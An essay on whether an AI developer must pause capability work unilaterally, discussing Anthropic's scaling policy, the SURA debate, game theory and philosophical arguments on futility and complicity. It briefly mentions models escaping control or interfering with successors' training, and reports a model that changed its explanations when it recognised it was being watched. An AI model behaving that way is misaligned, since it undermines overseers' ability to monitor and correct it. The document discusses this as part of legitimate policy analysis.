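# Whether an AI developer must pause for safety when success depends on others

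## What would it mean for a developer to be required to pause alone?

A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Some of the people who run and staff these companies believe that development is moving too fast to be safe, but expect that the others would carry on if their own company stopped. A lone pause, or unilateral pause, is when one developer stops some of its capability work (work that makes its systems able to do more) for the sake of safety, and its rivals have not agreed to stop. Whether a developer can have a duty to do this is a case of an old problem in moral philosophy about what one party owes when a good result depends on how others behave.

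The work in dispute has three overlapping stages. A developer first trains a model by running a learning algorithm over very large amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips, then trains it further with feedback on particular tasks. Inside the company, staff test the model, write software with it and, increasingly, use it to help build the next one. Finally, the company releases the model to customers. A model can be dangerous well before its release. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) separated the risks of deploying a model from "containment risks", which arise from merely possessing one. A thief might steal the model and use it to make weapons, or it might escape the company's control during internal use.

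### How the question arose

In that 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet its own safety procedures. The pledge did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, but that this would not make it acceptable for its own to do so. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic described its protocols as unilateral and the commitment to pause as perhaps their most notable aspect.

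Anthropic withdrew the pledge on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was a collective action problem, because the level of risk depends on all frontier developers together. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old rule as a trigger that would have stopped training unless the company could be certain of safety. This somewhat overstates the 2023 text, which tied the pause to the company's own procedures and asked for evidence of safety, not certainty. The changelog in a later text of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)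 lists four further versions by 8 July.

Two months after that, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to do only the first of these on its own. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the call, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, while Elon Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow but said that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had halted some of their own work for short periods. In November,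 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added in a parenthesis that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he did not make this conditional on what rivals did.

The question took its present form from a dispute that began in the autumn of 2026, when the essayist Scott Alexander published "Against SURA" on the forum LessWrong. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted Alexander's definition in a reply that November. Under that definition, individual "alignment-pilled" companies (those that take seriously the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) are "morally obligated to stop unilaterally", whether or not they think the race would go on without them.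 Under SURA, like-minded employees should also quit, whatever their role and however their employer compares with its competitors, and a like-minded country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries race on. Alexander also defines SURA as having no plan for what happens if the race continues.

This wording comes from an opponent, and few people accept the requirement it describes. Zvi says that the full version is rare and that even a weak version, with some fallback, is a minority position. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander attacked the least defensible kind of lone pause and ignored the kinds that end if nobody follows. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, puts the emphasis on individuals. He presents SURA as the idea that someone who thinks their company is recklessly building a potentially world-ending technology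 should leave at once and explain why to the media and governments. Alexander himself had once mocked people who treat every proposal for a pause as a proposal to pause alone. In his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of an American–Chinese agreement protests that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, while his opponent keeps denouncing one. That dialogue is about countries, though, so it is poor evidence of what people think a company must do.

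In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But he denies that such a company must stop even if both of those fail.

### What a pause stops

Irving describes two kinds of pause a company could make. A narrow capability pause ends only the frontier training runs, while a wider one also ends small-scale research aimed at raising capability. Researchers can find a better training method in small experiments, so under the narrow pause a company might restart with much of its progress intact. In either case, Irving would move staff to alignment research and products. The company could also keep selling its existing models, because, as the supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* points out, it can stop training new models and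 still run the present ones.

Withholding is a different measure, in which the developer trains the system but does not release it, or releases it without some of its capabilities. This keeps a dangerous model from customers but does not reduce the containment risks, and staff can still use the model to speed up work on its successor. Anthropic's 2026 policy treats internal use as a hazard in its own right, because models that a company relies on heavily might be able to interfere with the training of later ones.

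The kinds of pause differ mainly in what starts them and what ends them.

| Kind | What stops, and when | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended pause | One developer's capability work, at once | No stated date or condition, if rivals continue |
| Limited pause | One developer's capability work, at once | A stated date, or the failure of rivals to respond |
| Conditional pledge | Nothing, until named others also pause | Whatever the pledge provides |
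| Coordinated pause | The work that shared terms cover, for every party | The shared terms |
| Withholding | Release of a system or of some capabilities, while training goes on | The developer's own decision |

Anthropic's 2023 pledge fits none of these rows neatly. The company promised to pause alone until its safety measures caught up, which might have taken weeks or never happened. The 2026 policy moved towards the conditional pledge, with commitments to follow the industry-wide recommendations where Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

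Irving cautions that a conditional pledge to pause isn't necessarily easier to ask for than an unconditional pause. A company that has made one must decide whether its rivals have really stopped. The evidence is ambiguous and takes some game theory to interpret, and he thinks companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that pauses unconditionally can define the pause to suit its own teams.

### Four verdicts on a lone pause

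A developer is required to pause alone if continuing would be wrong after weighing the reasons on every side, including what the company would lose and how the pause would affect what rivals do. The pause is optional if neither pausing nor continuing would be wrong. Philosophers call an optional act supererogatory if it is morally better than the alternative, usually at some sacrifice to the person who does it, but nobody could justly blame a person for declining. The standard example is running into a burning house to save a stranger. A lone pause might also be wrong, for instance if it handed the lead to a more reckless company and so made disaster more likely. The developer would then have a duty to keep going.

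If a pause would do some good, a developer has a reason to pause, but it may have stronger reasons not to. Even if pausing would be admirable, a company that declines doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. Under Zvi's presumption, people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. A good enough reason would defeat that presumption, whereas the plank that Alexander attacks rules out the most common reason, that others will race on anyway, from the start. Someone can reject the plank and still think that most developers, in their actual circumstances, ought to pause.

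Whether a pause is required, optional or wrong also depends on its scope, length and timing. A developer might have a duty to stop for three months but no duty to stop indefinitely, or it might be wrong to stop all research but optional to hold back one release. The developer has to choose before it knows what its rivals will do, so blame usually depends on what it could reasonably believe when it chose. By that standard, a company that pauses on good evidence that others will follow has not done wrong if they race ahead instead.

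Whether a developer must pause is a separate question from whether pausing is good business. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also says that responsible practices attract recruits, and that rival companies then take an interest in the same practices. If he is right, a developer could recover part of what a pause costs it. But profit does not make an act right, and a developer may have a duty to pause even if doing so would ruin it. The financial effects are therefore only one consideration among others in the moral question.

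The requirement could also be legal. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would include limits on speed. Someone can support a law that binds every developer and still deny that any developer must act as if it already existed. It's also consistent to believe developers have a moral duty to pause but not trust any government to enforce it.

Whether employees should resign is also a separate question. One engineer's departure does not halt a training run, and someone who works on safety may do more good by staying, even at a company that ought to stop. An employee might also have personal reasons to leave a company that is doing nothing wrong. SURA combines the two questions, and Vitalik's version is almost entirely about resignation.

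### Outcomes and prohibitions

Some moral views judge acts by their expected outcomes. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. On maximising consequentialism, the simplest of these views, the right act is always the one with the highest expected value. A developer must then pause if pausing has a higher expected value than every alternative, once rivals' responses are counted, and must continue if continuing does. A different forecast of those responses can therefore change what the developer must do. Because the best act is always required, the developer has a choice only when the best options tie exactly, and no act can be admirable for going beyond duty. Milder versions require only results that are good enough, or allow people to give some extra weight to their own interests.

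The other family, which philosophers call deontological, forbids some acts even when forbidding them leads to a worse outcome. A surgeon may not kill one patient to supply organs for five, though four more people would live. The most relevant prohibition here is on exposing people to grave danger without their consent, and it applies more strictly to what an agent does than to what the agent fails to prevent. A developer that builds a dangerous system endangers people itself, but if it pauses and a rival builds the system, the rival has endangered them. Anthropic's 2023 footnote has this structure. Few defenders of such prohibitions think they are absolute, and many allow breaking them to prevent a large enough disaster. Zvi's position is close to this. He says he is not a deontologist but finds racing to superintelligence "rather deontologically evil", and he grants that at some point the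 balance of harms and benefits might force a person to do it anyway.

The families of moral theory do not divide cleanly into those for and against pausing. Someone who judges only by outcomes may expect a lone pause to save many lives, and someone who believes in prohibitions may think that careful development does not violate any.

### Two games

Game theory can compactly describe how each developer's choice depends on the other's. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each either pause or continue without knowing what the other has chosen. In the tables below, 4 marks a developer's best outcome and 1 its worst. The numbers rank the outcomes but do not measure how much better one is than another.

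In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer would most like to continue while the other pauses.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A continues** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. So A does better by continuing, whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true of B. Both continue and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Trust does not help, because a developer that was certain its rival would pause would still prefer to continue.

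The assurance game swaps the top two places in each player's ranking.

| Assurance game | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 4, B 4 | A 1, B 3 |
| **A continues** | A 3, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Now A prefers to pause if B will pause (4 rather than 3) and to continue if B will continue (2 rather than 1). Both pausing and both continuing are stable outcomes, meaning that neither player would gain by changing course alone. The players can get stuck in the second, which is worse for both, just because they doubt each other. The game is also known as the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if every one of them stays at his post.

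Which table fits depends on what the developers want and believe. A company that cares mainly about market share and thinks the dangers are remote has the preferences of a player in the prisoner's dilemma. One whose leaders think a careless race could kill them along with everyone else has reason to rank a joint pause first. Amodei's September essay seems to reflect the second ranking, since he writes that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. But public statements are weak evidence, because a player in the prisoner's dilemma also gains when its rival pauses and so has a motive to praise pausing. This is one reason Amodei treats outside evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment. The two developers may also have different preferences. If A has those of the assurance game and B those of the prisoner's dilemma, B will continue whatever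 A does, so A does better to continue too.

In practice, rivals can see a lone pause, at least in part, before they decide, which can change the outcome. Suppose A moves first and pauses. In the assurance game, B then does best to pause too, so the pause becomes joint. B is then matching A, meaning that it pauses because A did and would not have paused otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, B continues and A ends up with its worst outcome, at least if the two meet only once and B has no reason to expect later punishment or reward.

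Both tables show what each developer prefers, but not what it is morally free to do. Even if A would do better by its own ranking if it continued, a duty can require someone to accept the outcome they rank last. For example, a witness has to tell the truth even when it means losing a friend.

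## Is a developer excused because someone else would build the system anyway?

The usual defence of carrying on is that rivals would build the same system anyway. Laid out in steps, this futility argument runs:

1. If this developer pauses, someone else will build the dangerous system about as soon as it would have appeared otherwise.
2. Whoever builds it, the system will be about equally safe.
3. So the pause would not change the danger to anybody.
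4. A developer is not required to make a sacrifice that changes the danger to nobody.
5. So this developer is not required to pause.

Premises 1 and 2 are forecasts about rivals. Premise 4 is a moral claim, and some philosophers reject it even if the forecasts are right.

Someone who thinks a lone pause would hand the lead to a more reckless company can't use this argument, because they believe that pausing makes matters worse and so reject premise 2. Vitalik describes Alexander's fallback plan, for use if a general pause fails, as one in which the good companies build the dangerous system first, with as long a lead as they can get, and use the lead to make it safer. That plan makes sense only if it matters who builds the system. A company can't consistently say both that it makes no difference who builds the system and that it had better be the one to do it.

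### How complete must displacement be?

Displacement occurs when rivals do the work that a pausing developer gives up. Premise 1 requires displacement to be complete, or very nearly so. Suppose that a developer accounts for 30 per cent of frontier progress, and that at the present rate a dangerous system will arrive in 36 months. If the developer stops for good and its rivals make up two-thirds of what it would have done, total progress slows by 10 per cent and the system arrives in 40 months, a delay of four months. With the same invented figures, a six-month pause delays the system by about eighteen days.

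How much of a paused developer's work rivals would replace depends partly on what the developer does with its researchers and chips. If it lays off the researchers and gives up the chips, competitors can hire the researchers and rent the chips. Under the kind of pause that Irving describes, the company keeps selling its products and moves staff to alignment research, so fewer of these resources become available to competitors.

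Drafting, the progress that followers make by learning from the leader, also counts against full displacement. Remmelt (2026), in *If ‘bad guys’ don't pause, do you?*, asks the reader to write a policy for an AI company from eight premises. One is that the "bad guys" will want to keep scaling up their systems whatever the company does. Another is that they learn from the company and so build their most advanced system sooner than they otherwise would. If both are true, rivals will want to carry on after the leader pauses, but they will progress more slowly without a leader to copy. If the effect is large, a leader's pause could slow total progress by more than the leader's own share. Remmelt offers these as premises without measuring the effect, and they fit a leader much better than a company in fourth place, from which rivals have little to learn.

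The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Zvi thinks racing obviously uses up valuable time to some extent, but says that "we can talk price", meaning how much time and how valuable it is. A delay of eighteen days would probably achieve very little, but four months might matter a good deal if safety researchers were close to a result or governments were negotiating.

A developer can't be sure of any of this, and in *Reasons and Persons* Parfit (1984) counts it as a mistake to ignore very small chances when the stakes are very large. Suppose a developer is 95 per cent confident that its pause would change nothing, but thinks that if it is wrong, the pause would cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. The expected cut is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, which for eight billion people is four million lives in expectation. Being almost certain that a pause would be futile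 is therefore a much weaker reason not to pause than being certain. This doesn't settle what the developer should do, because the same arithmetic applies to any chance that the pause would do harm.

### The weapons chemist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover points out that this defence, if valid, would excuse almost any wrong, since someone is always willing to be a hired killer or to run a gas chamber. But he thinks anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find the defence very hard to refute.

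Glover separates the futility argument from a weaker excuse, that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of class notes, calls this the principle of divisibility. The principle rebuts a developer's plea that it is only one of several contributors to a dangerous rate of progress. It doesn't rebut the futility argument, in which another bandit would take any beans that the first one left.

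Kagan (2011) describes a harder case for consequentialists, in which the results are bad if enough people do something, yet no individual's act seems to make a difference, whatever the others do. Frontier AI does not fit this pattern well, because a handful of companies do most of the work and each company's share is large enough to see.

When a weapons scientist says that someone else would take the job anyway, a common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thinks this question doesn't help. A fair description of the act must include the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job, and asking what would happen if everyone acted that way then gives the same answer as asking about the single act. If the description leaves out what others will do, the answer may be different, but acting on it can be disastrous.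 For example, a state that disarms alone because it would be good if every state disarmed may be annihilated.

Glover relies instead on the side effects of refusing or accepting. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can look for more useful research, which the person who takes the job might not have done. Colleagues who respect him may think a little worse of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts, years of acting against his convictions may corrupt him. These effects vary with the person. A refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter enormously, but most scientists don't attract that kind of public interest. Glover concedes that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

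A frontier developer is much closer to Russell on that scale. Its rivals, its recruits and several governments would notice a pause, so a pause would very likely have some side effects, though this doesn't show that anyone would follow. Continuing has side effects too. Glover distinguishes someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, from someone who doesn't vote, which makes nobody else's voting harder, and thinks that only the first is unfair. The class notes from Pomona College record the objection that not doing one's part can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. A developer in a race fails even Glover's more lenient test, because by continuing it makes it harder for any willing rival to hold back.

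### George and his integrity

Two years before Glover's essay, Bernard Williams used a similar case to attack utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), George is a chemist in poor health, with small children, who can't find work. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such research, but if he declines, the post will go to a man who has no scruples about it and will probably pursue it with more zeal. So George's refusal would make things somewhat worse, while in the futility argument a refusal only fails to make them better.

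A utilitarian will tell George to take the job. Williams objects that this treats the convictions George has built his life around as one more item in the sum, which can be outweighed because another man would do the job more zealously. Utilitarianism also leaves no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than what others do. If George must drop his convictions whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best outcome, his actions no longer come from anything he stands for, and in that sense he loses his integrity.

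Glover is unconvinced by the idea, which he connects with Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture. Solzhenitsyn said there that a brave person takes no part in the lie, which may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover replies that others usually suffer when one person keeps his hands clean. He also thinks the principle depends on a doubtful doctrine, that doing something with a foreseen bad result is worse than deliberately letting the same result happen. He adds that a person can overrule a strong moral feeling without ceasing to be himself. Someone appalled by animal experiments, for example, may think about medical research and decide that the first reaction went too far.

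Williams's argument applies only partly to a company. George has a single life that the job would divide, whereas a company has a charter, owners and a changing staff. A company founded to build AI carefully might even claim that its integrity requires it to continue. The argument from integrity fits the individual employee better. Special responsibility does apply to a company, which answers for its own training runs in a way that it doesn't answer for a competitor's.

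### Two gunmen

Parfit reaches a similar verdict without appealing to integrity. In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", he imagines that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and that either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we judge each act only by its own effects, neither X nor Y harmed anyone, so neither did anything wrong. Parfit finds this absurd. He concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

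This needs a rule for who belongs to the set. Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm by all behaving differently. For the shooting, that group is X and Y. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all behaved differently, but adding Astaire makes no difference, so he is innocent. Suppose five developers each build a system that is enough on its own to cause a catastrophe. The smallest group is all five, so none of them is excused by the fact that the other four would have caused it anyway. If this is right, premise 4 fails as a general principle, because a developer can act wrongly by building even when its restraint would have saved nobody.

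Another of Parfit's cases supports the developer's excuse. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y knows this, and can save somebody else's life by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thinks Y should do it. If X had not given the poison, Y would not have killed anyone, so X alone is the smallest group that could have prevented the death by acting differently, and X is the real murderer. A developer looks like Y if it builds only because its rivals are building and prevents some great harm by doing so.

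Every developer would like to be Y, but it's difficult for all of them to be Y at once. Suppose two developers can see what the other does, and each builds only because the other is building. Either could then end the race by stopping, so premise 1 is false for both. If one of them would build regardless, only the other can perhaps claim to be merely reacting, and it must still show whom it saves. This argument is weaker with five developers, because each might be willing to stop only after the other four had stopped, and then no single pause would end the race.

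By Parfit's accounting, a developer that excuses itself because rivals would build the system just as soon and just as well can't also cite the system's benefits to the world. Parfit imagines a rescuer who can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and who knows that somebody else will certainly save the life. The rescuer should save the arm, because the first person will live in any case. Likewise, those rivals would deliver the medicines and the economic growth just as soon anyway. The developer's remaining reasons to continue are its own revenue and whatever influence it gains, and the influence counts only if it changes something.

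Even so, X's restraint does not help the victim if Y shoots anyway. What one member of a group owes when the others won't do their part is a question about joint duties.

### Danger without consent

Another argument for pausing does not depend on what rivals do. When Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. His accusation rests on the prohibition on exposing people to grave danger without their consent. People do not consent to a danger merely because a rival would have exposed them to it anyway.

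But we all impose risks on people who have not agreed to them. A parent driving a child to school imposes a tiny risk of death on every pedestrian along the route without asking them. Banning all such risks would end driving and most of industry, so the prohibition must apply only above some threshold, and philosophers have not agreed on one. British roads kill roughly one person in 40,000 each year, or one in 4,000 over a decade. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make its systems safe, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than one in ten. That is over 400 times the risk from the roads. His estimate is one man's judgement, and it covers AI from every source, so it doesn't establish any single company's share. Still, if five developers each accounted for a fifth of the risk, each would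 expose everybody to about 80 times the danger from all the country's drivers combined.

The risks from traffic and frontier AI differ in more than size. Most pedestrians also travel by road and depend on deliveries, the law limits speeds, and insurers compensate the injured. So it is reasonable to say that people accept the risks of traffic even though nobody asked them individually. Nothing comparable covers the risk from frontier AI, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

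For smaller risks, it matters whether we consider the risk to each person or the total expected deaths. Suppose a training run adds one chance in 100,000 of killing everyone. For each person, this is about the risk of dying in British traffic over five months, and a rule concerned with individuals might permit it. Across eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 80,000. Parfit argues for counting the total. He thinks we may reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer may not ignore the same chance of killing a million. If there are many reactors with many components, each of which could fail on any day, the one-in-a-million risk will soon have been taken a million times. Developers train models repeatedly, so they too would have to count the combined risk of all their training runs.

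Whichever way we count, a developer whose leaders estimate the added danger at one percentage point or more exceeds even a risk threshold loose enough to permit driving. A developer that believes, on good evidence, that its next model adds almost no danger might not exceed it. So the constraint forbids particular training runs rather than AI development in general.

Glover recounts a second case from Williams that bears on whether a developer may override the constraint to prevent a greater danger from others. A visitor to a small South American town finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. They offer to free nineteen if he will shoot one himself. Williams says only that it isn't obvious the visitor should accept. Most people find the case for accepting strong, because the man he shoots would die anyway and the other nineteen would live. A developer could make the same kind of case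 if its own system carried some risk but greatly reduced the risk from its rivals' systems. Everyone it endangered would then be safer on balance, and might even agree to the danger if asked. Whether any actual developer is in this position is a separate question, and every company in a race has a motive to believe that it is. Vitalik thinks the careful and the openly domineering versions of this reasoning lead to the same plan, and that both assume "we are the good guys".

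The futility argument can't justify such an override, because it assumes that the danger is the same whether or not the developer builds. Similarly, if the visitor shot one prisoner and the soldiers then shot the other nineteen, he would have prevented no deaths that could outweigh the prohibition. A developer that relies on futility therefore has to claim that the prohibition doesn't apply when the victims end up no worse off, but the two gunmen could make the same claim.

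### Complicity in what rivals build

Suppose a developer stays in the race, and a rival's system does damage that it would have done even if the developer had paused. Can the developer share the blame for that damage?

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people are accountable for what they do together, regardless of how much difference each person makes. In his example, the 1945 firebombing of Dresden, so many aircraft took part that no single crew affected the outcome. Each crew is still accountable because it meant to do its part in the raid. Rival developers have no common plan, since each is trying to beat the others, so this account gives little reason to blame one of them for another's disaster. It applies much better inside a company, where an engineer who means to do her part in a training run is accountable for it, as the bomber crews were for the raid, even if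 her colleagues would finish it without her.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) ties complicity to causal contribution. The contribution must be of a kind that could have been essential to the wrong, even if it didn't make the difference. A developer whose rivals learn from its models and methods, as Remmelt supposes, knowingly contributes in this way. So it can bear some blame even if the rivals would have built the same system anyway. But Lepora and Goodin also hold that complicity comes in degrees and that a good enough purpose can justify it, as when aid workers fed refugees in camps that perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide controlled. Complicity therefore gives a developer a reason to stop contributing, perhaps by publishing less and guarding its models better, but doesn't by itself require a pause.

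The same question arises for customers. According to Zvi, Alexander's case against SURA includes a parallel with the ordinary use of frontier models. Alexander's point is probably that a principle strict enough to condemn working for a frontier company, regardless of what difference the work makes, would also condemn paying for a subscription. This should trouble anyone who says that effects never matter. A subscriber's money goes towards the next training run, and if she replies that the run would happen without her twenty dollars, she is using the futility argument.

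Zvi calls the parallel between developing a system and subscribing to it very confused. He sees it as just the old excuse that someone else will do the evil thing, which he says he fully rejects, and he is appalled at the suggestion that developing something that might kill everyone is no different from the marginal economic effect of using it. Lepora and Goodin's account of degrees of complicity supports him. The developer decides on the training run, carries it out and can call it off, while the subscriber is one of millions and makes none of those decisions. By Glover's principle of divisibility, the subscriber does bear a fraction of the responsibility, but one so small that ordinary benefits could outweigh it. The parallel does show that a sensible principle has to allow for degrees of complicity, but not that the developer's degree is low.

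Zvi's position also has a problem. He is not a deontologist and would ultimately let costs and benefits decide, so he can't ignore what rivals will do, which is one of the largest factors. He can still consistently reject an appeal to rivals that ends the discussion before anyone has estimated how much of the work they would take over.

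## Could pausing alone make a catastrophe more likely?

Some people claim that a lone pause could make a catastrophe more likely, because a less careful company would then be the first to build the most powerful systems. Anthropic used this harm argument to explain why it withdrew its promise to pause, and Scott Alexander uses a version of it against SURA.

### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

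Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, but GovAI points out a small exception in a footnote. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor were scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely unless somebody stopped it, and AI could help with the defence. The second version, in 2024, broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

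Version 3.0 based the whole policy on the reasoning behind the exception. Anthropic writes that what matters from society's perspective is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would then determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer carry out useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

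A pause would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace only if they were close behind. If Anthropic stopped, the next-fastest company would set the pace, and its protections might be about as good as Anthropic's. The worry that pausing would hold back safety research applies more to a long pause than a short one. A company that stops training can still study the models it has, and under Irving's plan it would have more staff to do so. After a year or two, though, the newest models elsewhere might behave so differently that the research no longer applied to them.

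In the post announcing the change, Anthropic gave more practical reasons. The company had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its tests were often inconclusive. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly. And some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible". A company that promised to pause until it had such security could be promising an open-ended pause.

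Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. (A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.) Anthropic will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

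These promises include no delay in the most worrying case, in which a close rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and "clear evidence" about rivals may be rare because companies keep their best models private for months. However, if it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies continuing partly by the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in overseeing the company, must both approve.

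GovAI disliked the new policy at first, then came round to it. Its assessment describes three options for Anthropic. The company could have kept the pledge and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which GovAI thought preferable because it had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. This is a good argument against making promises that nobody will keep, but it doesn't show that keeping this one would have done harm. GovAI also says that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously, and might have galvanised others to act, a benefit that Anthropic's two reasons leave out.

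### Holding a lead in order to spend it

Alexander's version of the harm argument starts from his fallback plan, Plan C. In Vitalik's summary, safety-minded companies race now and widen their lead over the others as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. They then put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it "at the last possible moment" before the other companies catch up. If one of the safety-minded companies stops today, it will have less of a lead to contribute when the lead is most needed.

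In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi reproduces an exchange in which Alexander gives a really good version of the plan a better than 90 per cent chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answers that he finds it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander explains that he puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent, and that he cut that by a little more than half because a really good Plan C would be a much better world than he expects. He therefore reached his figure by adjusting a general impression, not by estimating how much safety a company can produce in six months.

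In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) makes a simpler argument. Companies can reduce the danger by monitoring models more closely during training, or by stopping whenever something looks risky, but both take time and money. Decker argues that companies can afford these precautions only if they have some market power and a lead over at least the trailing companies. He says that if the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. Mechanize, a company in the AI industry, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

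Alexander wants to save the lead for one long pause at the end, while Decker wants companies to have enough slack to be careful throughout. Both arguments work only if the developer considering a pause is safer than the rivals who would overtake it, can turn a lead into safety, and will actually stop to do so when the time comes. Its own work must also not speed up its rivals so much that the lead is worth little.

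### Is the developer safer than its rivals?

Each company knows far more about its own precautions than about others', and most of the published evidence comes from the companies themselves. Even one company's record can be hard to interpret. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI found that the share of misaligned outcomes in one test of computer use fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and the model changed its explanations when it recognised it was being watched. If it's unclear whether OpenAI's newer model is safer than its older one, ranking OpenAI against Anthropic will be even harder.

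If a company pauses, the company already in second place will probably take the lead. The argument that pausing does harm therefore depends on how much more careful the pausing company is than that rival, even if it is far more careful than the most reckless developer in the world.

Vitalik objects that every racer can reason this way. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* says the typical argument is that somebody will inevitably build superintelligence, so it had better be one's own company or country. If five developers each sincerely believe they are the safest, at least four of them are wrong. So a developer should not put much weight on its confidence that it is the safest if it has no other evidence.

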